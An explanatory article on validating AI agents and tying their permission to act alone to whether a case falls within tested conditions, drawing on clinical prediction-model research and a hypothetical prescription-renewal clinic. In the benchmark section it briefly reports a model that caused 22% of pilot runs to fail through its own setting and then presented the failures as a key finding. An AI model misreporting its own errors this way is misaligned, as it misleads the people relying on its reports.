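# Making an AI agent's permissions depend on whether its model is still valid for the current input

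## What "validated" means for a model, and what an agent is permitted to do

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as looking things up, running other programs, changing records and sending messages. It chooses each step based on the last. Whoever deploys an agent usually tests it first, on a limited set of cases from a particular place and period. Once deployed, the agent handles cases that nobody picked in advance. The test results are a fair guide to how it will do on these cases if they resemble the tested ones. Otherwise, even accurate results can be a poor guide, and they no longer give much support for the agent's permission to act alone.

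The remedy is to tie the agent's permissions to the conditions under which its model was tested. The deployer records those conditions and checks whether new cases meet them. When they don't, the deployer limits what the agent can do on its own until new evidence justifies restoring the permissions. Medicine has the longest experience with this kind of checking. For decades, researchers have measured how models that predict patients' risks lose accuracy in new hospitals and in later years.

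A hypothetical clinic uses an agent to renew blood-pressure prescriptions. When a patient asks for another three months of tablets, the agent reads the patient's record, checks the latest blood pressure and kidney tests, and uses a prediction model to estimate the risk that the same dose will do harm. It then either sends the renewal to the pharmacy or passes the request to a clinician, which is called escalation. The clinic tested the agent on one year of its own requests, all from patients aged 40 to 75.

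### Ranking patients, and getting the risk right

A clinical prediction model uses facts about a patient to estimate the probability that the patient has a condition now or will have an event later. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Its developers used data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. A later study tested it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour.

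Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the event above those who don't. The usual measure is the c-statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it. For yes-or-no outcomes, it equals the AUC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. ADNEX scored 0.91 in the later study. Because the c-statistic measures only ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that it would stay the same if every ADNEX probability were divided by 100, even though a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery.

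Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies: of the patients to whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 should have the event. The simplest check is the observed-to-expected ratio (O:E), the number of events that happened divided by the sum of the predicted probabilities. Two further measures come from fitting a small equation to the outcomes, where *p* is the model's prediction:

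$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The calibration slope is *b*, which is ideally 1. A lower slope means that the predictions are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The calibration intercept is the estimate of *a* with *b* fixed at 1, and is ideally 0. A positive intercept means that the predictions are too low on average.

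Suppose a model predicts a 20% risk of an event for 300 patients and a 50% risk for another 300, which makes 60 + 150 = 210 expected events. If 100 patients in the first group and 200 in the second have the event, O:E is 300/210, or 1.43. The odds are double the predicted odds in both groups (1:2 rather than 1:4, and 2:1 rather than 1:1), so the intercept is ln 2, about 0.69, and the slope is exactly 1. The c-statistic is 0.67, close to the 0.66 that correct predictions would have given. If the counts had been 90 and 120 instead, the total would be 210, O:E would be 1.00 and the intercept would be 0. Someone who checked only the total would find no problem, even though the slope would be about 0.32.

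Real models fail in both ways. In the later study, ADNEX ranked the women well and spread its predictions about right, but the predictions were too low, with an O:E of 1.23, an intercept of 0.81 and a slope of 0.93. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, tested a model of death after a heart attack on 38,642 patients and got an O:E of 1.01 but a slope of 0.72, because the model overstated risk for the patients it rated most at risk.

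Calibration matters because a person or an agent acts when a predicted risk crosses a threshold. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease that British researchers had tested on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with a c-statistic of 0.776 against 0.771 for QRISK2. But it overestimated risk, so with treatment starting at a 20% risk, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

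### What a validation covers

Validation means measuring a model's performance on data with known outcomes. Internal validation uses data from the same population used to build the model, with resampling or splitting to correct for the bias of testing a model on the data it was fitted to. This correction matters most when data are few. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) repeatedly built a model of death after injury from samples of different sizes, with ten of its fourteen inputs pure noise. When tested on the same data used to build them, the models from small samples had c-statistics from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 when all the data were used.

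External validation tests a model on cases from a different place, time or setting. Riley and colleagues distinguish two purposes for it. Reproducibility is whether the model performs as well again on similar patients. Transportability is whether it still works in a deliberately different setting, such as a hospital when it was developed in general practice. Good reproducibility is only weak evidence of transportability.

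Collins and colleagues call the word "validated" arguably misleading, because it sounds like a seal of approval when it may mean only that someone ran a study, and because performance varies so much between places and periods that no study can permanently establish how well a model works. It is more useful to ask what the study covered. For an agent, the validated conditions are the inputs, setting, period, tools and model version under which someone measured its performance. Applicability means that the existing evidence covers the current case.

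Sound validation evidence may not apply to a particular patient. Riley and colleagues note that even a flawless validation on data from UK Biobank, a large British research cohort that recruited people aged 40 to 69, would leave doubt about a patient of 75. At the invented clinic, the year of test results is still correct when a woman of 82 makes a request, but it describes other people and may not hold for her.

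A model can also stop being valid over time, even if the original study had no mistakes. EuroSCORE, a model of the risk of death in heart surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred, as patients and surgical practice changed from those in its original data. *Perioperative risk scores* (Bedford, Redfern and colleagues, 2024) uses it as its example of calibration drift, the worsening of calibration over time.

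### Three departures, one of them invisible

*X* denotes the patient data the model receives, and *Y* denotes the outcome. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) defines three kinds of shift by what changes and what stays the same.

In covariate shift, the mix of patients, *P(X)*, changes, while *P(Y | X)*, the risk for a patient with given characteristics, stays the same. The paper's example is a model trained on elderly patients and used on younger ones. The clinic would face covariate shift if a neighbouring practice closed and its patients, who were older and took more drugs, signed up.

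Label shift is a change in the outcome rate, *P(Y)*, while patients with the outcome look the same as before, as do patients without it. During an outbreak, for instance, a far larger share of the patients a diagnostic model assesses are sick than in its training data, but the sick patients have the usual symptoms.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome, *P(Y | X)*. For example, a new guideline might lower the target for blood pressure. A renewal that every clinician at the clinic would have approved in March would then be wrong in April, even if the patient's record had not changed.

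Covariate shift is by definition a change in the inputs, so it can be detected there given enough cases. Label shift usually changes the inputs too, because when more patients have the outcome, more patients look like those who have it. A pure concept shift doesn't change the inputs. In the example of 600 patients above, suppose the odds of the event doubled. If this happened because the event became more common, while affected and unaffected patients each looked as they always had, the 50% group would grow from 300 to about 333 of every 600 patients, and someone counting could notice. If the relation between inputs and outcome changed instead, the groups would stay at 300 each, and no one could detect the change until the outcomes came in.

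In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on 1.37 million consumer loans. When he altered the outcomes but left the applicants' data alone, four monitors of the model's inputs and outputs did not change at all in any period. This follows logically from the fact that none of the monitors uses outcomes, so the experiment mostly confirms what was already known. The limit still matters in consumer credit, where lenders wait 12 to 36 months to learn how a loan turned out. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) restates it for models that rank company shares.

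It is possible, within limits, to tell the two visible shifts apart. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) found that a changed disease rate is easiest to detect from a model's outputs, while a change of scanner or patient group is easiest to detect from image features. With 250 mammography exams, comparing outputs caught 25% of scanner changes, while nearly all the ways of comparing image features caught at least 80%. The paper's method classifies each detected shift as changed cases, a changed rate, or both, and has no category for a changed relation.

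In practice, the shifts also occur together. The 2019 paper by Van Calster and colleagues describes a model of coronary artery disease developed on patients, 31% of whom had the disease. In Innsbruck, 44% did. The higher rate alone should have made the predictions too low. Instead, they were too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63), so something besides the rate had changed.

### The model and its harness

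With an agent, more than the patients can change. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, defines an agent as "a model plus a harness", where the harness is everything except the model. At the clinic, the harness consists of the agent's instructions, its memory, its access to patient records, its link to the pharmacy and the code that runs them.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, make the definition exact. A harness consists of three procedures, *C*, *U* and *T*, wrapped around a model *m*. Write *s* for the current state (the history, files, plan and remaining budget) and *t* for the number of the step. In slightly simplified notation, the agent keeps going round the loop

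$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim m(c_t), \qquad (s_{t+1}, o_t) \sim U(s_t, a_t)$$

until a stopping rule *T* ends the run. So *C* assembles the text that the model sees, the model responds with an action *a*, and *U* carries out the action, collects the result *o* and updates the state. The model appears in only one of the three expressions.

Wang and colleagues measured how much the harness matters by running five openly available models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. On average, the choice of model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness 12%, the fit between particular models and harnesses another 12%, and chance variation between runs 18%. Some individual differences were more pronounced. For example, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.36 in one harness and 0.80 in another on questions about long patient histories. That test had only 23 questions, and none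 of the models was among the strongest of 2026, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere. On that test and the one on clinical calculations, most of the gap between harnesses came from whether the agent gave an answer at all.

Test results therefore apply to the combination of model and harness. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* likewise treats evaluating an agent as evaluating both together. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had got worse. Willison (2026) wrote in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the "models themselves were not to blame". The causes were three separate faults in the harness, including a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning during a session and a new instruction to be less wordy, which hurt the quality of the code. Anthropic reported that its internal tests did not at first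 reproduce the problems.

### Able, permitted, and good at it

What an agent can do depends on its model and the tools the harness gives it. The clinic's agent may hold a login that would let it prescribe anything in the pharmacy's catalogue. The clinic decides what the agent is permitted to do, and might allow only renewals of four common drugs at an unchanged dose. Measurements show how well the agent does those renewals. People easily confuse capability, permission and performance, most often by treating a good score as permission.

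A permission level is how far the agent may go without a person. Published scales of agent autonomy divide the range in various ways, but for the clinic four levels will do:

1. No action. A clinician handles the request, and the agent stays out of it.
2. The agent proposes and a person approves. Nothing reaches the pharmacy until a clinician has agreed.
3. The agent acts, and a person reviews afterwards. The renewal goes out at once, and a clinician looks at it within, say, a day.
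4. The agent acts alone. No one routinely looks at the individual renewal.

The agent's permission level can differ from case to case. A man of 60 with steady readings falls within the conditions the clinic tested, so the agent might renew his tablets on its own. That same morning, the agent should only make proposals for the woman of 82, even though it has made no mistake, because the clinic has no measurements for patients like her.

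Prediction models are an imperfect guide to validating an agent. A prediction model returns one number, which someone can eventually compare with one outcome. A renewal takes the agent many actions, including finding the right record, picking the latest kidney test, reading the dose and writing the order, and an early error carries into the later steps. If each of ten steps independently went right 99% of the time, the whole chain would go right about 90% of the time, and a c-statistic doesn't measure that kind of reliability. A risk model's equation also stays the same until someone refits it, whereas a supplier can change an agent's harness overnight, even when the patients haven't changed. The clinic can apply the O:E ratio, the intercept and the slope directly to the risk estimate inside its agent, but it has to build its own measurements for the rest of what the agent does.

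## Writing down the conditions the agent was validated for

An applicability statement lists the conditions under which an agent's performance was measured, in a form that software can compare with a new case. Medicine already has documents with much of the same information, but these describe a model as a whole, and researchers write them for people to read. The clinic needs an answer for each request before the agent sends anything to the pharmacy.

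### What clinical documents record

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging prediction models and the studies behind them. It separates a study's quality from its applicability, which is whether the study is relevant to the assessor's intended use of the model. Assessors first write down that use, including the population, setting, outcome and timing. They then rate their concern about the applicability of the participants, predictors and outcome as low, high or unclear. The participants may differ from the intended population, the study may have defined, processed or timed its predictors differently, or the model may predict something other than what the assessor needs to know, or over a different period. "Unclear" means that the study reported too little to tell.

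Suppose a supplier built the risk model in the clinic's agent using data from hospital outpatients, with kidney tests from the same week, to predict kidney injury within a year. The clinic wants to use it on general-practice patients whose last kidney test may be ten months old, to decide about the next three months of tablets. An assessor would have reason for high concern in all three areas, even if the supplier's study was careful.

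This comparison is only possible if the researchers reported the details. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that every study of a prediction model should cover as far as they apply. Several could go into an applicability statement almost unchanged: the target population and intended purpose, the dates when data collection began and ended, the type and number of centres, who was eligible, how and when each predictor was measured, and the outcome with its time horizon. Researchers must also identify differences between the data used to build the model and the data used to test it. For new models, they should describe how to handle missing or poor-quality inputs. This matters more for an agent acting alone, because there is no clinician to notice when an input is missing or poor.

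People often use models without reading the papers that describe them, so Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, designed a one-page "Model Facts" label for clinicians, based on food and drug labels. The idea came from their experience with a model that estimates, when a patient is admitted, the risk of dying in hospital. The model had done well in several tests, and its developers meant it to prompt earlier conversations about palliative care. The idea for the label arose after someone asked whether the model could also be used to decide who should go to intensive care.

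The developers' fact sheet in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* rules out using the model to prioritise patients for intensive care. That use could have done great harm. An earlier model had rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. A hospital that rationed intensive care by such a model would withhold the treatment that had kept their risk low. The patients and inputs would have been the same as in the intended use, so an applicability statement has to name the decision as well as the patients.

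Sendak and colleagues' example label for a sepsis model gives the model's name, location and version, how it calculates its score, how well it performed, directions for use, and warnings. Under the label, clinicians should use the model only in settings where someone has evaluated it, and not after a patient's first episode of sepsis. They should not use it in intensive care without further evaluation, or let it assign treatment automatically. A hospital that adopts the model needs a new label. The designers offered the format for discussion and said it still needed rigorous testing. Clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* thought such information should preferably be part of the software. They also thought clinicians may ignore it if it is hard to find or badly structured.

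In the United States, buyers may soon find this information harder to get. Since January 2025, certified health-record software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", including the tool's intended population, its known limits and how its developers validated it (Nonalgorithmic, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?*, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports that a rule finalised in October 2026 by ONC, the federal office for health information technology, eliminates these "model cards". The rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (ONC, 2026), takes effect around the start of 2027. An American clinic that wants to write an applicability statement may then have to ask for the details in its contract with the supplier.

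### Borrowing from chemistry and driving

Toxicologists use models that predict from a chemical's structure whether it is toxic, which can spare an animal test. In 2004 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted five principles for judging whether such a model is fit for regulatory use. One is that it must have a defined domain of applicability, the range of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable. The simplest way to define the domain is to record the lowest and highest value of each input in the training data and flag any chemical that falls outside a range. A chemical can lie inside every range, though, and still combine values in a way that no training chemical did. A distance measure from regression called leverage catches many of these cases:

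$$h = x^{\top}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}x$$

Here *x* holds the new chemical's inputs, and each row of *X* holds the inputs of one training chemical. If the model has *p* coefficients and *n* training chemicals, the average leverage in the training data is *p/n*, and a common warning threshold is three times that. With 5 coefficients and 100 chemicals, the threshold is 0.15.

Engineers of automated cars instead draw the boundary around operating conditions, such as the type of road, the weather and the time of day. SAE J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, calls the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. A manufacturer might restrict a traffic-jam feature to motorways, at up to 60 km/h, in daylight and without heavy rain. The car can check all four conditions as it drives. When the car is about to leave the domain, a level 3 system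 asks a person to take over, while a level 4 system has to bring the car to a safe state without help.

The chemical domain lets users measure how far a new case lies from the cases the model was built on, but it includes no plan for a case that falls outside. The driving domain has a boundary that can be observed during operation and is tied to a fallback, but its designers choose that boundary, so it is only as good as the testing they did inside it. An agent's statement needs limits drawn from the tested cases, as in chemistry, and a response prepared for each limit, as in driving.

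### How well distance predicts loss

All of this assumes that a model does worse the further it gets from its original conditions. Researchers can test this with the Tufts registry of cardiovascular prediction models. A search for external validations of the registry's 1,382 models, which were published between 1990 and 2015, found 2,030 validations, but 58% of the models had none.

For each of the ten conditions with the most models, clinical experts wrote a rubric for judging how similar two groups of patients were. Each rubric covered recruitment setting, main inclusion and exclusion criteria, type of treatment, treatment era and length of follow-up. Two clinicians then rated each validation population as closely related, related or distantly related to the population in the model's original data. The study team settled any disagreements.

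A c-statistic of 0.5 is no better than guessing, so the researchers measured how much of the advantage over guessing had gone:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{validation}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{development}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{development}} - 0.5} \times 100\%$$

The last column below applies each median to a model that scored 0.80 on its original data.

| Populations | Validations | Median change | Middle half of results | 0.80 would become |
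|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closely related | 123 | −3.7% | −13.2% to +3.1% | 0.79 |
| Related | 862 | −9.0% | −27.6% to +3.9% | 0.77 |
| Distantly related | 717 | −17.2% | −42.3% to 0% | 0.75 |

On average, models lost 9.8 percentage points more performance in distantly related populations than in closely related ones, after adjustment for other features of the studies (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 18.8). But the two groups overlap a great deal. A quarter of the closely related validations showed a loss of more than 13.2%, and a quarter of the distantly related ones showed no loss. Across 94 validations of one version of EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery model, the c-statistic ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

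The medians also need some care, partly because the closely related group included tests on a held-back part of the original data, which tend to overstate performance. A c-statistic can also fall because the new patients are more alike and so harder to rank, even if every predicted risk is right. Only about half of the validations reported any measure of calibration, so the study compared the groups on ranking alone. For the clinic, a large distance is a good reason to hold back permission until someone has tested the agent on such patients, but a poor guide to how badly it would perform.

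The rubric also took a lot of clinical judgement. Patients in an emergency department and patients already admitted may look alike in their records, but a model built on one group can fail on the other. Someone who knows the patients has to make this judgement when writing the statement, because software can't make it by itself. The software can then apply it to every request.

### What an agent's statement adds

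The five domains describe patients and their care. An agent's performance also depends on its harness, so its statement needs six more fields.

The first is the exact model version. A product name isn't enough, because a supplier can move the same name to a newer model. The second is the instructions. The clinic can record them as a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file. Editing even one character of the file changes the code. If the statement for Claude Code had listed only the model version, it would have stayed true throughout the harness faults of spring 2026.

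The tools need their own entry, listing each tool's version and what the agent may do with it. Memory also needs an entry, because if the clinic tested the agent with an empty memory and then lets it keep notes, after six months the model's input will include text that was never part of any test.

Task phase matters because the agent's performance can differ between reading the record, estimating the risk, drafting the order and sending it. The clinic might have good evidence for the first three but too little for sending it. Task length matters because errors accumulate, so results from short tasks don't carry over to long ones. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, going from ten steps to thirty would cut the success rate from about 90% to about 74%.

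### The clinic's statement

Suppose the clinic's tests covered requests from July 2025 to June 2026. Each condition $c_i$ in its statement is either true or false for a request $x$, but the harness may be unable to find out which. The statement as a whole therefore has three possible results:

$$A(x) = \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if every } c_i(x) \text{ is true} \\ \text{false} & \text{if any } c_i(x) \text{ is false} \\ \text{unknown} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

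The clinic and the clinical limits below are invented. "Propose only" means a clinician has to approve every renewal until someone fixes the problem.

| | Condition | Data source | If the harness can't read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The patient is aged 40 to 75 | Date of birth in the patient record | Escalate |
| 2 | The patient joined the clinic at least 12 months ago | Registration date | Escalate |
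| 3 | The drafted order is for one of the four tested drugs, at the dose a clinician last signed, for three months | Drafted order and signed prescriptions | Hold the order and escalate |
| 4 | The latest systolic blood pressure is under six months old and between 110 and 159 mmHg | Readings in the patient record | Ask the patient for a reading and check again |
| 5 | The latest kidney filtration rate (eGFR) is under 12 months old and at least 45 mL/min/1.73 m² | Laboratory feed, including the unit | Escalate, and never fall back on an older result |
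| 6 | The date is before 1 July 2027, and the clinic's blood-pressure guideline is the edition from the tests | System clock and guideline register | Propose only, for all patients |
| 7 | The model version and the instructions match the tested ones | Version reported with each model response, and fingerprint of the instruction file | Propose only, for all patients |
| 8 | The tools and their versions match the tested list | Harness configuration | Propose only, for all patients |
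| 9 | The agent's memory holds nothing from earlier requests | Memory store | Clear the memory and start again |
| 10 | The agent has taken no more than 15 steps when it is ready to send the order | Step counter in the harness | Hold the order and escalate |

Ordinary code in the harness should check the conditions against the original data. If the clinic relied on the model to report the patient's age, a model that had opened the wrong record would also pass the wrong age to the check. The harness accounts for the task phase by running checks at different times. It can test most conditions before the agent starts, but it has to test conditions 3 and 10 just before the order goes out. If the agent fails only at that last step, its work is still useful, and a clinician can look at the draft.

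For the man of 60 with steady readings, all ten conditions are true. For the woman of 82, the first is false, so she is outside the validated conditions whatever the others are. A woman of 58 had her kidney test at a hospital that sent the result as a scanned letter, so the fifth condition is unknown. She may be like the patients the agent was tested on, and someone at the clinic only needs to type in the number. If the harness recorded "unknown" as "false", the clinic might spend money on retesting the agent when it should be repairing a data feed. Neither "unknown" nor "false" allows the agent to act alone, and separate permission rules determine what it may do instead.

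Some of the limits are decisions. The clinic chose the expiry date of 1 July 2027 so that someone would have to look at the question again, not because a year of test results showed that the limits should expire then. Every added condition also leaves more requests for clinicians to handle. If each of the ten conditions were true for 97% of requests, independently of the others, all ten would be true for only 74%.

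### Common faults

One fault is including a condition that nobody measures, such as "the patient is clinically stable", when no field in the record shows whether it is true. Having the language model judge stability from the notes would make the check depend on the model whose reliability is in question. The clinic could use a stand-in, such as no hospital admission in the past 90 days. The statement should mention that this would miss a recent admission if the discharge letter hadn't arrived yet.

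Another is a condition so broad that it excludes nothing. "Adults with high blood pressure" is true of almost everyone who asks the clinic for these tablets. The clinic can find such conditions by running the statement over a few months of real requests and counting how often each condition is false. A patient condition that is never false is probably too broad. Conditions 7 and 8 are different, because they should stay true until someone changes the agent. The clinic can test those checks by altering a spare copy of the agent and seeing whether they fail.

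A range can also be too broad in a less obvious way, when few of the tested cases fall in part of it. If only six of 2,000 tested requests came from patients over 72, "aged 40 to 75" is wider than the tests support. The chemical ranges had the same problem. Combinations make it worse, because the clinic may have tested plenty of patients in their early forties and plenty with weak kidneys, but hardly anyone in both groups. Recording the number of tested cases beside each range, and for the most important combinations, would show these gaps.

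The hardest faults to find come from conditions that everyone took for granted, often about how the data are stored. For example, laboratories report creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, in either milligrams per decilitre or micromoles per litre. A reading of 5.0 in the first unit is a sign of failing kidneys and equals about 442 in the second. A model that expects micromoles per litre and receives 5.0 will treat those kidneys as excellent. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tests for such problems by giving a model the same clinical facts in different encodings and counting how often its decision changes. On 99,492 hospital records, changing the encoding made almost no difference, but the results on this test depended on the model, so a deployer has to run the test on its own system.

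Inputs can also disappear. One of the data sets in *RISED* was the 2024 round of a US government health survey, which had dropped its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. Of the seven health data sets, this one had the decisions most sensitive to the risk threshold, with up to 64.2% of them flipping when the threshold moved. The missing questions may be the reason, but the study included only one round of the survey, so it can't show how much they contributed. At the clinic, a software update that removed a field from the patient record could have a similar effect if the agent took the blank to mean nothing was wrong. The harness should therefore treat a condition as true only when it has found an actual value, with its unit and date.

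## Testing the agent where it will work before it acts alone

The clinic could write its applicability statement from a year of tests on its own requests. Many deployers start with less, often only a supplier's results from other places. They have to measure how well the agent performs on their own cases, at first in ways that keep its mistakes from affecting anyone.

### Why results from elsewhere are not enough

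Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* that no study can settle whether a model is valid, because patients and measurements vary between places and over time.

Patients differ between centres even when a study admits them by the same rules. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres in seven countries, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models had c-statistics of 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and 0.85 to 0.93 at the others. When researchers tested 104 models of cardiovascular disease on new patients, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Adjusting for the mix of patients raised it to 0.68, so about a third of the drop came from the new patients being more alike than the original ones.

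Measurements differ between hospitals because they use different equipment and their clinicians ask questions in different ways. A deep learning model for finding hip fractures on X-rays had a c-statistic of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without a fracture who were matched on age, sex, weight and similar characteristics, the c-statistic fell to 0.67. When they also matched patients on the scanner used and the priority of the X-ray order, it fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's success came from the hospital's routines, which another hospital may not share. Van Calster and colleagues warn that a model can also do worse on inputs measured under a stricter protocol than the one its developers used.

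Change over time means that even a good local result has an expiry date, though usually nobody writes it down.

The Wang model, which estimates the risk that a patient with COVID-19 will die in hospital, shows how much a model's performance can vary from place to place. Researchers tested it on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The pooled results were a c-statistic of 0.77, an observed-to-expected (O:E) ratio of 0.65 and a calibration slope of 0.50. These pooled results describe an average place, so a hospital considering the model needs the 95% prediction interval, the range where the result from a new place should fall 95 times in 100. The interval was 0.63 to 0.87 for the c-statistic and 0.23 to 1.89 for O:E. If the model predicted 100 deaths at a new hospital, the actual number could plausibly be anywhere from 23 to 189.

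The interval for the slope, 0.34 to 0.66, is below 1, so a hospital could expect the predictions to be too extreme even before it had collected any local data. The O:E interval includes values above and below 1, so the hospital would need local data to know whether to adjust the predictions up or down.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend a validation study in each place before anyone uses a model there. They cite a rule of thumb that such studies need at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 2% of the clinic's renewals led to harm, the study would need 5,000 to 10,000 renewals. A small clinic would have to pool its data with similar practices or accept a much less certain answer.

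### A sepsis model used in hundreds of hospitals

In 2018, Epic Systems, a health-record software company, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults in the university's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The model scored each patient every 15 minutes.

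The model's AUC at Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. With alerts starting at a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays (6,971) but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis (1,709). Only about one flagged stay in eight involved sepsis. The model did flag 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all patients with sepsis. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled the outside studies of the model and found a similar AUC of 0.65.

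Some of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong, but it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that a single model had an AUC of 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which definition the researchers used.

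Test results also depend on whether evaluators count patients or individual predictions. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, many researchers evaluate such models per patient, so a patient with sepsis counts as caught if even one earlier score crossed the threshold. The alternative is to judge each prediction separately. Suppose a patient develops sepsis after 24 hours, and ten of the 96 scores before then were above the threshold. Per-patient evaluation records one success. If every score before the sepsis should have been high, per-prediction evaluation records ten successes and 86 failures. If scores should be high only in the four hours before sepsis, that applies to just the last 16.

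Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, scored the second version of Epic's model both ways. These are the results for Michigan, with the same patients and the same alert threshold throughout:

| What the researchers scored | AUC | Share of sepsis cases or predictions caught |
|---|---|---|
| Each hospital stay | 0.82 | 60% |
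| Each prediction, for sepsis within 4 hours | 0.75 | 25% |
| Each prediction, for sepsis at any later time in the stay | 0.72 | 19% |

The same product can therefore have very different AUCs in two studies even if it works equally well in both. A buyer can't compare the AUCs without knowing each study's outcome definition, scoring rule and time horizon.

The second version performed better than the first, but its performance still varied between hospitals. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had first tuned the model on its own past patients. The encounter-level AUC ranged from 0.82 at Michigan to 0.92 at MetroHealth in Cleveland. To catch 60% of patients with sepsis, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more patients even with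 the software working correctly.

The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet. The researchers excluded them on Epic's advice, which removed 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the health system. The published AUC therefore gives a hospital no evidence of how well the model works for those patients.

### Benchmark scores and real work

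Buyers of AI agents often have benchmark scores instead of a supplier's clinical study. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November test of six models on Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level at the top of the index, but on Epoch's own tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher.

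In an earlier round described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), graders scored models against a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average, which Hong and colleagues still count as failure because a person would have to find and fix every mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, which someone who read only the finished report could easily have believed.

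The models made basic charts well enough that Epoch dropped the task from the test and now partly automates it. Granting permission this way is sensible because it depends on results for a particular task rather than the model's general standing.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the October round had only 11 tasks, all from a single employer. The two leading models might rank in the opposite order at another employer. Neither the index nor Epoch's tasks would show which model reads kidney tests more reliably, so the clinic has to test both models on its own requests.

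### Silent running, approval and review afterwards

A deployer can run these tests in three stages, each of which lets the agent do more than the last.

In silent running, the agent works on live requests, but its answers go only into a log. Clinicians handle the requests as usual and don't see the log. The clinic has to replace every tool that changes something, such as the pharmacy link, with a dummy that records the agent's order and returns a realistic reply. Live requests are a better test than old records because staff have usually added late results and corrected mistakes in the old records, while in real use the agent has to work with whatever information is available at the time.

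Someone then compares the agent's answers with the clinicians' decisions. Where the two differ, the clinician isn't always right. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven expert radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. The clinic should have another clinician settle each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the agent. That clinician should also check a sample of the cases where the agent and the first clinician agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

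Silent running can also help with an upgrade. When the four health systems switched to the second version of Epic's model, they kept the first version running in the background. This let Wong and colleagues compare both on the same patients, and the old version had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84. The clinic could instead run a new version of its agent silently before relying on it.

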